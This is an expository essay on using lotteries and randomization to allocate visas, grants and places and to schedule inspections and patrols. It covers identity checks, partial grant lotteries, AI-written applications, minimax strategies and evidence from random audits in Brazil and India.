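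Checking identity excludes some people. For the H-1B lottery, DHS first proposed to accept only passports, which stateless people may be unable to get. It considered an exception for them but feared that one person could enter twice, once with a passport and once as stateless, and USCIS had no way to check at that stage. After objections, it agreed to accept other travel documents too. Few people were at risk of exclusion, since only 89 of nearly two million H-1B visas between 2010 and 2022 went to people with no nationality. A lottery for food aid or emergency housing would have many more applicants without papers.

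### Proving that an entrant is a different person

USCIS can rely on passports because governments issue them and the winner has to travel on the one in the registration. Many online draws have neither advantage. In 2002 the computer scientist John Douceur showed that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, a system cannot in general stop one participant from posing as many, which he called a Sybil attack. *Identity Amortization* (2026) examines systems that demand some resource for each identity, and how much more of it a participant really needs to add another. The extra amount can be very small, because one computer or phone can often serve many accounts.

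Another way to detect fake accounts is to examine who vouches for whom. A fraudster can create thousands of accounts that vouch for one another, but may persuade only a few real people to vouch for any of them, so the fake accounts form a cluster with few links to the rest. This works only if honest users are well connected to one another. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* cites work by Schoenebeck and colleagues, who showed that attackers at the edges of a network can defeat such methods.

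Proof of personhood ties each identity to one person. The simplest version is a "pseudonym party", where people gather in many places at the same hour and each receives one token. Nobody can attend two gatherings at once, so nobody can collect two tokens. The method is cheap and needs no documents, but it excludes people who are ill, at work or far from a meeting place.

Biometric systems compare a new person's face, fingerprints or irises with those of everyone already enrolled. The best-known project, World, scans irises. Critics worry about what happens to the scans, and an iris, unlike a password, can't be changed after a leak. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting scans there.

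Cryptography can limit how much an organizer learns about entrants. After one identity check, a person's phone stores a secret number. To enter a draw, the phone combines the secret with the name of the draw to produce a tag, and attaches a proof that the secret belongs to someone who has passed the check. The proof does not reveal who that person is. A second entry by the same person in the same draw would produce the same tag, so the organizer can reject it. The tag changes from draw to draw, so organizers can't use it to follow people between draws. Whoever did the identity check still needs a way to recognize people who try to enroll again.

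Researchers were still working on that part in late 2026. *BioBind* (2026) links a biometric check for duplicates to this kind of anonymous login. It builds on work for aid agencies, which need to avoid registering the same person twice without creating a list of refugees that someone could obtain and misuse. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes that a person vouch for every program that connects to a website. Governments may provide much of the underlying identity check. European Union countries are due to offer citizens digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, and EU rules adopted in May 2025 cover how organizations register to accept them.

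None of these methods stops real people from lending or selling their identities. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that World's credentials and similar systems limit entries only if people can't resell or share the credentials and automated agents can't generate them. If people will lend a credential for £5, then *c* is £5, which is far more than a penny but too little to deter extra entries when the prize is worth thousands. The H-1B draw avoids this problem because the visa goes to the person named in the entry, so borrowing someone else's passport number wouldn't get a stranger a visa they could use. A draw for trading cards lacks this protection because the winner can hand the cards to someone else.

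A lottery can't give each AI agent its own entry, because owners can copy their agents at almost no cost. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that proofs of personhood depend on a human body or a human's social ties, and that no current standard guarantees that two agents are independent. Until one does, a lottery open to agents has to count the people or companies that own them. People are easier to count than companies because one person can register many companies, a problem that arose in the H-1B lottery when each company got a ticket.

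## Lotteries among qualified candidates

A plain lottery suits visa interviews, where one applicant can use the slot as well as another. Research funders, employers and medical schools care who wins, so they can hold a partial lottery instead. Assessors judge the candidates first, and chance decides only among those they consider good enough or can't tell apart.

Suppose a funder has 100 proposals and money for 20. Its assessors fund the best ten outright, reject the worst 60, and draw ten winners from the remaining 30, giving each a one in three chance. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) describes the foundation's statistical version. The method estimates a range of plausible ranks for each proposal and compares it with the funding line, the rank at which the money runs out. A proposal wins outright if its whole range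 lies above the line and loses if its whole range lies below. If the range crosses the line, the proposal goes into the draw.

According to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025), most other funders that use draws have a simpler rule. They set a pass mark and draw among all the proposals above it, so even the best proposal can lose.

### The reward for polish

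When 30 proposals are about equally good, small differences in presentation decide which get funded. Applicants therefore spend weeks rewriting, and much of that effort cancels out, as trading firms' spending on speed does. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2018) cites a survey in which university staff spent 19% of their research time preparing grant proposals. The funder gains little from this work because it is paying for research, not proposals.

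Under a strict ranking, moving from 21st place to 20th raises a proposal's chance of funding from zero to certainty. In the draw above, moving from 35th to 15th makes no difference, but moving from 41st to 40th raises the chance from zero to a third, and moving from 11th to 10th raises it from a third to certainty. Applicants who know they are in the middle of the band can stop polishing, while those near either edge have a new reason to continue.

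Most applicants don't know how their proposals rank, so their incentive to polish them depends on the benefit of a slightly higher score, averaged over all 100 applicants. If scores follow a bell curve, a draw that settles near-ties reduces this benefit by only about 12% compared with a strict ranking. Drawing 20 winners from the best 60 proposals reduces it by 54%. Settling near-ties by lot is therefore a weak defense against polishing proposals.

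A wider draw protects better, but only under three conditions. Scores in the middle have to be mostly noise, or the funder throws away useful information. The pass mark has to be hard to reach by polish alone, or nearly everyone will reach it. The funder also has to limit entries, because every extra proposal above the pass mark is another chance to be drawn.

### What a draw costs in quality

Suppose the true quality of the 100 proposals averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds lie between 40 and 60. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between proposals. It ranges from 0, when scores are pure noise, to 1, when they have no error. The table gives the approximate average true quality of the 20 funded proposals.

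| Reliability of scores | Fund the top 20 | Fund 10, draw 10 from the next 30 | Draw 20 from the best 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0 | 62.3 | 56.4 |
| 0.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 54.6 |
| 0.25 | 57.0 | 56.1 | 53.2 |
| 0.1 | 54.4 | 53.9 | 52.0 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

A proposal that scores *z* standard deviations above the mean has an expected quality of 50 + 10*z*√*r*, where *r* is the reliability of the scores. The top 20 proposals average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, while the winners under the narrow draw average 1.23. The draw therefore lowers the winners' expected quality by about 1.7√*r* points. This loss shrinks as scores get noisier, from 1.7 points when scores are perfectly reliable to 0.9 when reliability is 0.25.

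However reliable the scores are, the narrow draw loses about 12% of what ranking gains over choosing at random, and the wide draw loses 54%. In this model, a draw of any width cuts the average benefit of a higher score by the same percentage, so a funder can't weaken the incentive to polish without weakening its own selection in proportion. The draw is worth having if the time it saves is worth more than the quality it loses, which is more likely when scores are unreliable, because less quality is then at stake. Gross and Bergstrom see a similar tradeoff, in which a partial lottery funds less valuable projects on average but wastes less of researchers' time.

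The draw never beats the ranking in the table. Goldberg and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the funder knows the statistical pattern of its reviewers' errors and the set of applications is fixed. They argue for randomizing because funders don't know that pattern. For instance, reviewers may be prejudiced against very original ideas to a degree that nobody can estimate. They propose choosing the odds to protect against the worst outcome consistent with the scores.

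### How noisy the scores are

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.24 between two reviewers of the same British proposal. If a single reviewer decides, that is close to the 0.25 row of the table. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) reports single-reviewer reliabilities of 0.17 to 0.37 from earlier studies in several countries. At those levels, a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

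Hesselberg and colleagues also analyzed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders, where average reliability was between 0.50 and 0.65. Only 3% of the disagreement came from some reviewers being generally harsher than others, so replacing or retraining the harsh ones would do little to reduce it.

Because reviewers' judgments are unreliable, the choice of reviewers affects which applications win funding. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites an Australian study that repeatedly simulated different sets of reviewers. In the simulations, 59% of the 620 funded grants sometimes missed out, and only 9% of all 2,705 applications won every time.

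Reviewers agree more about weak proposals than strong ones. According to *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund a proposal 81 to 82% of the time for weaker proposals, but only 33 to 35% of the time for the top-scoring ones. Part of this gap arises because two reviewers who each approve very few proposals will rarely approve the same one. Even so, the result gives more support for rejecting the worst proposals than for funding the best ones outright. However, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among reviewers of an earlier round of European fellowships.

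Reviewers can agree with one another and still be poor at predicting which research will succeed. Wang cites an analysis of 6,873 American heart, lung and blood grants. In a pair where one grant later produced a highly cited paper and the other did not, the panel would have ranked the successful grant higher about 52% of the time. The analysis covers only funded grants, so it doesn't show how well panels spot hopeless proposals.

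Wang's own study avoids that problem by using papers that a computer-science conference rejected. Researchers usually publish such papers elsewhere, so Wang could track citations for about 70% of the 10,625 rejected submissions. Wang then compared ways of choosing extra papers to accept. Papers chosen by average score ranked 7.75 percentile points higher for citations than papers chosen because one reviewer was unusually enthusiastic, a method that did about as well as a lottery. So the scores contained useful information even among rejected papers, and a lottery among all of them would have ignored it.

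A lottery sacrifices less quality when it is limited to candidates with similar scores. The 2009 American stimulus funded 165 medical research grants that had scored just below the funding cutoff, and their citations per dollar were not clearly different from those of 458 grants above it. Both studies use citations, which are a crude measure of quality.

### Funders that have used draws

New Zealand's Health Research Council was the first major funder to hold a partial lottery, in 2013, according to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*. In 2017 the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, added a draw to "Experiment!", its program for daring ideas. A jury still chose some winners, and the foundation drew others from proposals that had passed the jury's quality check. Two outside evaluators interviewed grant holders and compared awards before and after the change.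 They concluded that the draw could increase diversity and reduce bias, and that it suited unconventional research. Because the interviews were with grant holders, they are weak evidence about the quality of the research.

In 2022 the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began awarding its small grants by lottery among applications that passed a quality check. British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that the number of applicants rose by about 70%. About 60% passed the quality check in each round, so there is no sign that quality fell as the pool grew. Applicants of Asian heritage rose from 13% to 19% of the total, and their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%. Since both shares rose by six percentage points, the lottery seems to have changed who applied more than it changed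 who won among those who did. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it doesn't yet know how the research turned out.

The rise in applications adds to the assessors' work, although they no longer have to rank the proposals that pass. AI writing tools may explain part of the rise. But according to the Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, applications for the Academy's postdoctoral fellowships, which are not in the trial, grew by only 14% between 2022 and 2025. The draw itself probably attracted many of the new applicants. The Academy limits entry by barring anyone who already holds a small grant.

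A German foundation for innovation in university teaching holds its draw before reviewers assess proposals. In 2024 it received 6,033 short outlines, drew 500 at random, and asked only those applicants for full proposals. Reviewers then chose 152 of the 461 submitted. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, estimate that the whole process cost €4.2 million in people's time, 68% less than the €13.1 million it would have cost if everyone who was willing had written a full proposal. The process saved time because most applicants never wrote a full proposal, but the size of the saving depends on what applicants said they would have done otherwise.

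Drawing first also discards good and bad ideas alike, so the foundation relies on having many good ones. Reviewers rated the proposals they received about as good as they had expected. Women's share of awards rose from 38% in 2022 to about 47% in the two years with a draw. But the 2022 round was first come, first served, so the comparison doesn't show that women do better under a draw than under ordinary peer review.

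Researchers are divided about these schemes. Wang cites a survey in which applicants to the New Zealand scheme favored randomization by about two to one. In another survey Wang cites, scientists rejected a pure lottery but accepted a draw after peer review. In the German scheme, 49.6% of applicants preferred the draw and 47.8% preferred conventional review, but only 35% thought the draw was fairer. Most applicants liked that the draw was less work.

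### Applications written by AI

In Future Campus' *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape* (2026), an Australian researcher describes giving an AI tool the funder's criteria, some advice on good applications, and the title and aim of a failed proposal. After about twenty more prompts, the tool had produced an application clear and confident enough that it might have won with some polish.

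Research on Research Institute reports that applications to 12 funders rose by 57% between 2022 and 2025. Applications for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships for postdoctoral researchers grew fastest, by 142%. AI isn't the only cause. Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026) reports 7,710 applications for 373 early-career grants from the European Research Council (ERC), up 60% in a year, but the ERC had also just extended eligibility to people up to ten years past their doctorate. The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026) reports that applications for the ERC's grants for established researchers also rose, by 37% between 2024 and 2026, which the eligibility change can't explain.

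When anyone can buy polish for almost nothing, it no longer distinguishes proposals, and the pass mark excludes fewer of them. Bulla and Mikula (2026) found in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* that the share of Marie Curie proposals below the 70% threshold fell from about 20% to about 5%. In the 2025 round, reviewers assessed 16,836 proposals and passed 15,836, and the EU funded 1,610, according to NKS MSC's *Auswertung des Bewerbungsaufrufs HE-MSCA-Postdoctoral Fellowships (PF)-2025*. Some proposals that scored 97 out of 100 were not funded.

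Bulla and Mikula recommend lotteries. But a draw among all the proposals that passed would have given each one a 10% chance, hardly different from a lottery among everyone who applied, and would have rewarded anyone who could submit more proposals. AI therefore strengthens the argument that rankings are noise, but it also undermines the pass mark and the limit on entries, both of which a partial lottery needs.

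Funders have mostly responded by limiting applications or changing how they assess them. NIH (2025), the main American funder of medical research, reported that AI tools had let some investigators submit more than 40 applications in a single round. Since September 2025 it has accepted at most six applications per investigator a year, and it does not consider ideas substantially developed by AI to be original. The cap stops the most extreme cases, but NIH expected it to affect few people, so it does little when thousands of researchers each submit one or two more applications.

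UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, announced eight measures, none of which is a lottery (UKRI, 2026). They include caps on applications, interviews for riskier awards, rejection of weak proposals by staff, and a test of how AI would have judged past applications. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, notes that a cap on each university's applications makes universities do the selecting, and that they may be less practiced at it. The Swedish research council Formas did randomize part of a 2025 call, according to a process description cited in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026).

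The organizers of a British call for cybersecurity research used AI to reject half the applications before a person had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After protests, they agreed to reassess all of them. Yusuf tested six openly available models on 2,267 British proposals. The best model's scores had a correlation of 0.19 with a reviewer's, slightly below the 0.24 between two reviewers. Their correlation with a final panelist's scores was only 0.14, compared with 0.38 between two panelists. These were small models from 2025, so stronger ones may do better. But a model that scores about as well as one reviewer still gives noisy scores, and applicants can run similar models on their drafts before they submit.

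Other advisers want funders to judge researchers' records instead of their prose. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, warn that this would reward earlier luck. They cite a Dutch study of young researchers whose nearly identical scores fell just above or below a funding cutoff. Over the next eight years, those just above it received more than twice as much further funding as those just below. A lottery would also produce lucky winners, but it wouldn't favor the same kind of applicant every time.

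Evidence on which response works best is still scarce, because most of these measures are less than two years old and funders have published little about their effects.

### Adding chance to a model's ranking

When many employers rank job applicants with the same predictive model, they all make the same mistakes. Suppose ten companies use a model that wrongly places a good applicant just below the cutoff for an interview. That person gets no interviews. If each company instead held its own lottery that gave people near the cutoff a one-in-three chance of an interview, the applicant would have a 98% chance of getting at least one.

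Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson, of MIT and Northeastern University, propose a weighted lottery for such decisions. MIT's *When allocating scarce resources with AI, randomization can improve fairness* explains that the amount of chance depends on how uncertain the model's prediction is. If the model can barely distinguish between two kidney patients whose expected lifespans differ by five years, their odds of selection should be close. The researchers found the loss in overall benefit is often small. They warn against using these lotteries in criminal justice, where randomizing could harm people.

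A lottery among qualified candidates protects applicants from a model's errors. It does less to stop people from tailoring their applications to the model, which is a reason to randomize the scoring rule itself.

### Desert, accountability and effort

The most common objection to a draw is that the better candidate may lose. From the 1970s until 2017, the Netherlands admitted many of its medical students through a weighted lottery, in which better school grades gave better odds. In the 1990s, an applicant with an average of 9.6 out of 10 lost three times. After a public outcry, the government admitted every applicant with an average of 8 or more without a draw.

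That change supports partial lotteries more than it counts against them, because an average of 9.6 is not a near-tie. Close to the cutoff, there is much less reason to say that one candidate deserves a place more than another. With scores of reliability 0.5, the proposal ranked 18th out of 100 is truly better than the one ranked 23rd only about 55% of the time. Jain and colleagues also cite the philosopher John Broome, who argued that people with weaker claims to a scarce thing still have claims, and that always giving it to the strongest claimant ignores them. A weighted draw takes both claims into account by giving the stronger candidate better odds and the weaker one some chance. Anyone who thinks the best candidate has a right to the place will consider a draw fair only between exact equals.

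A draw is also hard to defend in public. Officials can't tell a losing applicant what was wrong with the proposal or how to improve it, and taxpayers may dislike seeing their money depend on luck. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* calls the risk to public trust a valid concern. A funder can still explain why a proposal passed or failed the quality check, and it can publish the odds. A panel that ranks near-equals also has to give reasons, but these may only rationalize random variation in its judgments, in which case a draw is more honest.

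The objection that lotteries discourage effort is strongest where the preparation is valuable in itself, as studying is. A medical school that drew lots among all applicants with a passing grade would weaken their incentive to study, though weighting the odds by grade would keep some of that incentive. The objection is weaker for grants, because the effort that a draw discourages goes mostly into the proposal. Researchers also have other reasons to do good work, such as publication and the respect of colleagues. But a funder that screens applicants on their past research and then draws among those who qualify does reduce the reward for doing that research well, and a wider draw reduces it more.

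## Unpredictable inspection and scoring against a smarter opponent

An institution may face an opponent who predicts its behavior much better than it predicts theirs. It can protect itself by choosing at random, because nobody can predict a fair coin toss.

In matching pennies, Ann and Ben each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then show it. If the pennies match, Ann wins £1 from Ben. If they differ, Ben wins £1 from Ann. If Ben can guess Ann's choice 70% of the time, he wins 40p a round on average. If Ann tosses her penny instead of choosing, Ben guesses right only half the time, and both players break even on average however intelligent he is.

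If Ann shows heads with probability *p* and Ben with probability *q*, Ann's average winnings are (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1) pounds a round. When *p* is one half, the first bracket is zero, so her average winnings are zero whatever *q* Ben chooses.

### What a mixed strategy guarantees

Ann's coin toss is a mixed strategy. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that a safe mixed strategy exists in every game between two players where each has a finite number of options and one player's gain is the other's loss. Let *a*ᵢⱼ be Ann's winnings when she picks option *i* and Ben picks option *j*, and let *x*ᵢ and *y*ⱼ be the probabilities they give to those options. The minimax theorem states that

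max over *x* of (min over *y* of Σ *x*ᵢ*a*ᵢⱼ*y*ⱼ) = min over *y* of (max over *x* of Σ *x*ᵢ*a*ᵢⱼ*y*ⱼ) = *v*

On the left, Ann announces her probabilities, Ben makes his best reply, and Ann picks the probabilities that leave her best off after that reply. On the right, Ben announces first. Both sides equal *v*, Ann's guaranteed value. Ann therefore loses nothing by publishing her probabilities, as long as Ben can't see the result of each draw.

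The right probabilities are often unequal. Suppose a company has one guard for two warehouses, holding goods worth £300,000 and £100,000, and a thief will rob one of them tonight. If the guard always watches the larger warehouse, the thief takes £100,000 from the other. If the guard watches the larger one with probability *p*, the thief expects £300,000 × (1 − *p*) there and £100,000 × *p* at the smaller one. The two amounts are equal when *p* is three quarters, and the thief then expects £75,000 at either warehouse. Choosing by a fair coin would be worse, since the thief could expect £150,000 at the larger warehouse.

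The guarantee can still be poor. The company in this example expects to lose £75,000 to a competent thief even when it plays perfectly. With ten equally valuable warehouses and one guard, the thief succeeds nine times in ten. Randomizing removes the thief's advantage in prediction, but it doesn't make up for having too few guards.

Lin, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Online Resource Sharing*, calculate such a guarantee for a more realistic problem. Several laboratories share a computer cluster that only one can use at a time. Each gets artificial money in proportion to its fair share, and the highest bidder for each time slot wins it and pays the bid. If a laboratory always bids the same amount for the slots it wants most, the others know how much it takes to outbid it, and it can't be sure of more than half of what its fair share would ideally be worth. If it draws its bids at random from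 a suitable range, it can be sure of about 59%, even if all the others act together against it. No bidding strategy could guarantee it more than about 63%.

A safe strategy also gives up gains against weak opponents. If Ben shows heads 70% of the time, Ann could win an average of 40p a round by always showing heads, while flipping a coin wins her nothing on average. But once she stops flipping the coin she is predictable, and Ben may have been favouring heads to get her to do that.

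The guarantee fails if the opponent can see the draw or do something the game doesn't include. A thief who learns each evening where the guard will be can rob the other warehouse every time. A thief might also bribe the guard or rob the delivery van, neither of which is in the game. The second problem matters a great deal against a smarter opponent, who is more likely to find an option nobody else thought of.

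### Yudkowsky's argument against randomness

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision-making, argues that randomness is useful only against an opponent. His *Worse Than Random* (2008) gives the example of a lock with 160,000 possible combinations. A program that tries 0-0-0-0 forever will almost certainly never open it, so trying combinations at random is an improvement. Trying them in order is better still, because it never repeats a failed combination and so needs about 80,000 tries on average instead of 160,000. He thinks that, in general, if a random method beats a fixed one, whatever made the fixed method bad also shows how to design a better fixed method.

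Choosing at random among several methods gives their average performance, and at least one of the methods must be as good as the average. Yudkowsky makes an exception for opponents who try to predict the choice, against whom "entropy can act as an antidote to intelligence".

Yudkowsky's *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008) discusses an apparent counterexample. The algorithm combines yes-or-no predictions from *n* experts and halves the weight of each expert who gets one wrong. If it always follows the side with more weight, it makes at most 2.41(*m* + log₂ *n*) mistakes, where *m* is the number made by the best expert. If it instead picks a side at random in proportion to the weights, it makes at most 1.39*m* + 2 ln *n* mistakes on average. With 16 experts, the best of whom makes 20 mistakes, the limits are about 58 and 33.

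Yudkowsky replies that these limits describe the worst case, in which the environment behaves like a hostile superintelligence that knows everything about the algorithm except its random numbers. If the environment knows those numbers too, the lower limit no longer holds. On ordinary problems, where nobody is trying to make the algorithm fail, he expects the version without randomness to do better.

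In a comment on *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed that randomness never helps on average if the probabilities of the different problems are known, but pointed out that it provably helps a method that has to work on every problem. Suppose a string of a million digits has 250,000 ones, all in the left half or all in the right half, and the task is to find out which. A program that reads the digits in a fixed order may need to read 250,001 of them, because the ones could be in the places it reads last. A program that reads digits at random has a one in four chance of hitting a one each time, so it needs about four digits on average, whatever the string.

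Yudkowsky did not dispute the result, but he wanted people to stop calling the setting the "worst case" and instead describe it as one with an adversary who can read everything except the random digits. Aaronson answered that computer scientists don't literally believe in the adversary, but plan for it because they don't know which problems their programs will have to solve.

Yudkowsky and Aaronson agree on the mathematics but differ on how often to plan for the worst. A tax office or a lender has less reason to choose between them, because it has opponents who study its rules. Those opponents needn't be superintelligent, since randomizing is worthwhile even against a slightly better player of rock-paper-scissors. But Yudkowsky's argument still applies to facts that an opponent can't change. An inspector who knows that some factories are dirtier than others, but picks which to inspect purely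 at random, may be wasting useful information.

### How much inspection is enough

When inspections are random, cheating doesn't pay on average if

*p* × *F* > *g*

where *p* is the chance of a check, *F* is the penalty and *g* is the gain from cheating. Suppose a factory saves £1,000 a month by switching off its filters, and the fine is £20,000. Monthly checks deter it if their probability is above 5%. At 4%, the expected fine is only £800, so a factory that cares only about money will switch them off.

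This assumes that every check finds the cheating and that a penalty always follows. If inspectors notice the cheating half the time and the courts punish half of those cases, the chance of a check has to be above 20%. A smarter cheater can't predict a fair draw, but may be better at hiding evidence or fighting the case.

Random checks can also reveal how common violations are. If a share *q* of all records breaks the rules, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one violation is

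1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

An auditor who samples 100 invoices from a very large pile has an 87% chance of finding a false one if 2% are false, but only about a 10% chance if 0.1% are. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs roughly 3/*q* checks, where *q* is the fraction of invoices that are false. That is 150 checks at 2% and 3,000 at 0.1%. Random inspection is therefore good at catching people who cheat often but bad at catching someone who cheats once for a very large gain. A sample of 100 will find a single fraudulent invoice among 10,000 only 1% of the time.

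### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil provides the best evidence on random inspection of governments. Since 2003 its federal audit agency has drawn municipalities by lot and checked how they spent federal money. It holds the draws in public, using the national lottery's machines. Ten to fifteen auditors then spend one or two weeks in each place. The agency's headquarters decides which projects they examine, so the auditors can't pick projects to favor a friend. By February 2015 the agency had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities.

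Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities that the lottery had picked for an audit before with ones it was picking for the first time. Because the draw was random, the two groups should have been alike in other respects. Corruption was 8% lower in the previously audited municipalities, and the earlier audit raised the likelihood of legal action by 20%. In municipalities with local media, each additional audited neighbor reduced corruption by 7.5%.

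An earlier audit doesn't change the odds of the next draw, so in theory mayors had no reason to respond to it. Avis and colleagues suggest that mayors don't know how many lotteries there will be and judge the risk from their own experience and their neighbors'. The perceived risk of inspection may therefore matter more than the true risk. Avis and colleagues attribute 72% of the reduction to fear of legal consequences, and much less to voters removing corrupt mayors.

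According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, the chance of an audit during a mayor's term ranged from 8.6% to 26.4%, depending on the state. If every audit found the corruption and led to punishment, the penalty needed to deter a mayor would be almost 12 times the gain at the lowest chance of an audit and about four times the gain at the highest.

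In a separate experiment in May 2009, the agency told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised their annual audit risk from about 5% to 25%. Litschig and Zamboni (2011), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, found that the share of purchasing processes with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points, and the share of audited money involved in corruption fell by about 10 points. The quality of health services did not change, although many people said that clinics were closed during opening hours or that they couldn't see a doctor when they needed one.

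Litschig and Zamboni attribute the difference to what happens after a check. Purchasing leaves a paper trail, and officials who rig it risk fines and prison. A health worker who doesn't turn up risks losing the job at most, and can dispute the patients' account. In the inequality, a fivefold increase in *p* does little if the chance of punishment is close to zero.

Even certain inspection doesn't necessarily stop theft. Avis and colleagues cite an experiment by Benjamin Olken on village road projects in Indonesia, where about 24% of the reported spending was missing. Telling villages that they would certainly be audited, instead of facing the usual 4% chance, cut the missing share by only eight percentage points.

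Officials can also move their corruption to places that auditors don't look. Litschig and Zamboni could not rule out that municipalities shifted it from federal money to other funds, or to later years. Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier, in *Playing Whac-A-Mole in the Fight against Corruption*, found evidence of such a shift. After an audit, municipalities employed more people in their water services, which the audits did not cover, and those services became less efficient. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, studied how the same audits affected appointed officials and found short-run improvement only in management practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities. The 8% average therefore probably overstates the fall in total corruption, since it counts only what the auditors examined.

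Random selection doesn't protect the later stages of an inspection either. Litschig and Zamboni describe a scheme in India in which a charity recorded whether nurses were present at randomly chosen clinics. Absences fell at first, but within eighteen months the scheme had stopped working because its own administrators had undermined it.

Audits on a known timetable seem to make it easier for people to behave well only when the results matter to them. In Puerto Rico, municipalities with an audit due shortly before an election had about 67% less corruption than those with one due shortly afterwards, but the difference disappeared by the next audits. Puerto Rico differs from Brazil in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the result is what one would expect if officials could anticipate the audits.

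### Assigning auditors at random

In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories have to submit a yearly report from a private auditor. The factories used to choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor who reported bad news could lose the customer. Some audits cost less than measuring the pollution would have, so the auditors must often have made up the numbers.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different auditing system on 473 factories over two years. Half of the factories kept the old arrangement. The other half had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random and who received a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate agency repeated a random 20% of these auditors' measurements on unannounced visits. In the second year, the auditors earned more if their figures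 matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, often just below it. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to do this. Auditors who worked under both reported more honestly under the new one. Factories under the new arrangement also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories cut the most.

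The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment. The fixed fee and the repeat measurements may have mattered just as much. Still, random assignment prevented the factories from choosing a lenient auditor, and random repeat visits prevented the auditors from knowing which figures they could safely invent.

### Random checks or suspected offenders

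A regulator with information about likely offenders can inspect them first. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) compared the two approaches in another experiment in Gujarat, with a sample of 960 factories (J-PAL, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). Factories in the treatment group got one guaranteed inspection in the first quarter of the year and a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. The regulator could not choose where these extra inspections went.

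Inspections roughly doubled, but compliance rose only slightly because the random visits found fewer of the extreme offenders whom the regulator punished most severely. When it chose which factories to visit, the regulator inspected half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate from a model that these inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. They also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, so better monitoring could have improved its choices further.

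This is strong evidence against purely random inspection where offenders are easy to recognize, but weaker evidence where they know how the inspectors choose and can change how they look.

Suppose that 10 of 100 factories break the rules and the regulator can make 20 visits. Random visits catch two offenders on average. If six of the ten offenders are among the 20 most suspicious-looking factories, visiting those 20 catches six. But if the offenders learn what arouses suspicion and make themselves look cleaner than the other factories, targeted visits catch none, while random visits still catch two on average.

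The regulator could also use 15 visits for the most suspicious factories and draw the other five at random. If the offenders haven't adapted and are spread evenly through the suspicious group, this catches about 4.8 offenders. If they have all disguised themselves, it catches about 0.6. The random visits also let the regulator check whether the targeting works. A regulator that visits only suspicious factories and finds nothing can't tell whether factories are obeying the rules or have learned to look innocent. If random visits keep finding offenders among the factories that looked clean, the offenders have learned to look innocent.

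The regulator can also give every factory some chance of a visit and suspicious ones a higher chance. Similarly, the guard with two warehouses watches the more valuable one three nights in four, but the thief can never be sure that the other is unwatched.

### Patrols that nobody can time

In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began to use this kind of weighted draw to schedule road checkpoints and dog patrols. Their program, ARMOR, came from the University of Southern California. It assumes that attackers will watch the patrols long enough to learn how often each place gets one. It sets the probabilities so that the attackers' best choice does as little harm as possible, then draws a schedule for each day. People who try to vary a schedule by hand tend to leave patterns, such as rarely sending a patrol to the same place twice in a row.

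Attacks on airports are too rare for anyone to measure how many the schedule has prevented, but drink-driving is common enough to measure the effect of checkpoints. In the Indian state of Rajasthan, the economists Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues had some police stations keep a checkpoint at the best location and others move it among three locations. The moving checkpoints cut accidents at night by 17% and deaths at night by 25%, while the fixed ones, which drivers can learn to avoid, had no clear effect.

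### Scoring people by a random rule

People also adapt to the rules that lenders, employers and universities use to score them. A lender may notice that people with steady savings usually repay their loans and start to approve anyone with £2,000 in the bank. Applicants who learn this can borrow the £2,000 from a relative for a week. The balance then predicts repayment less well.

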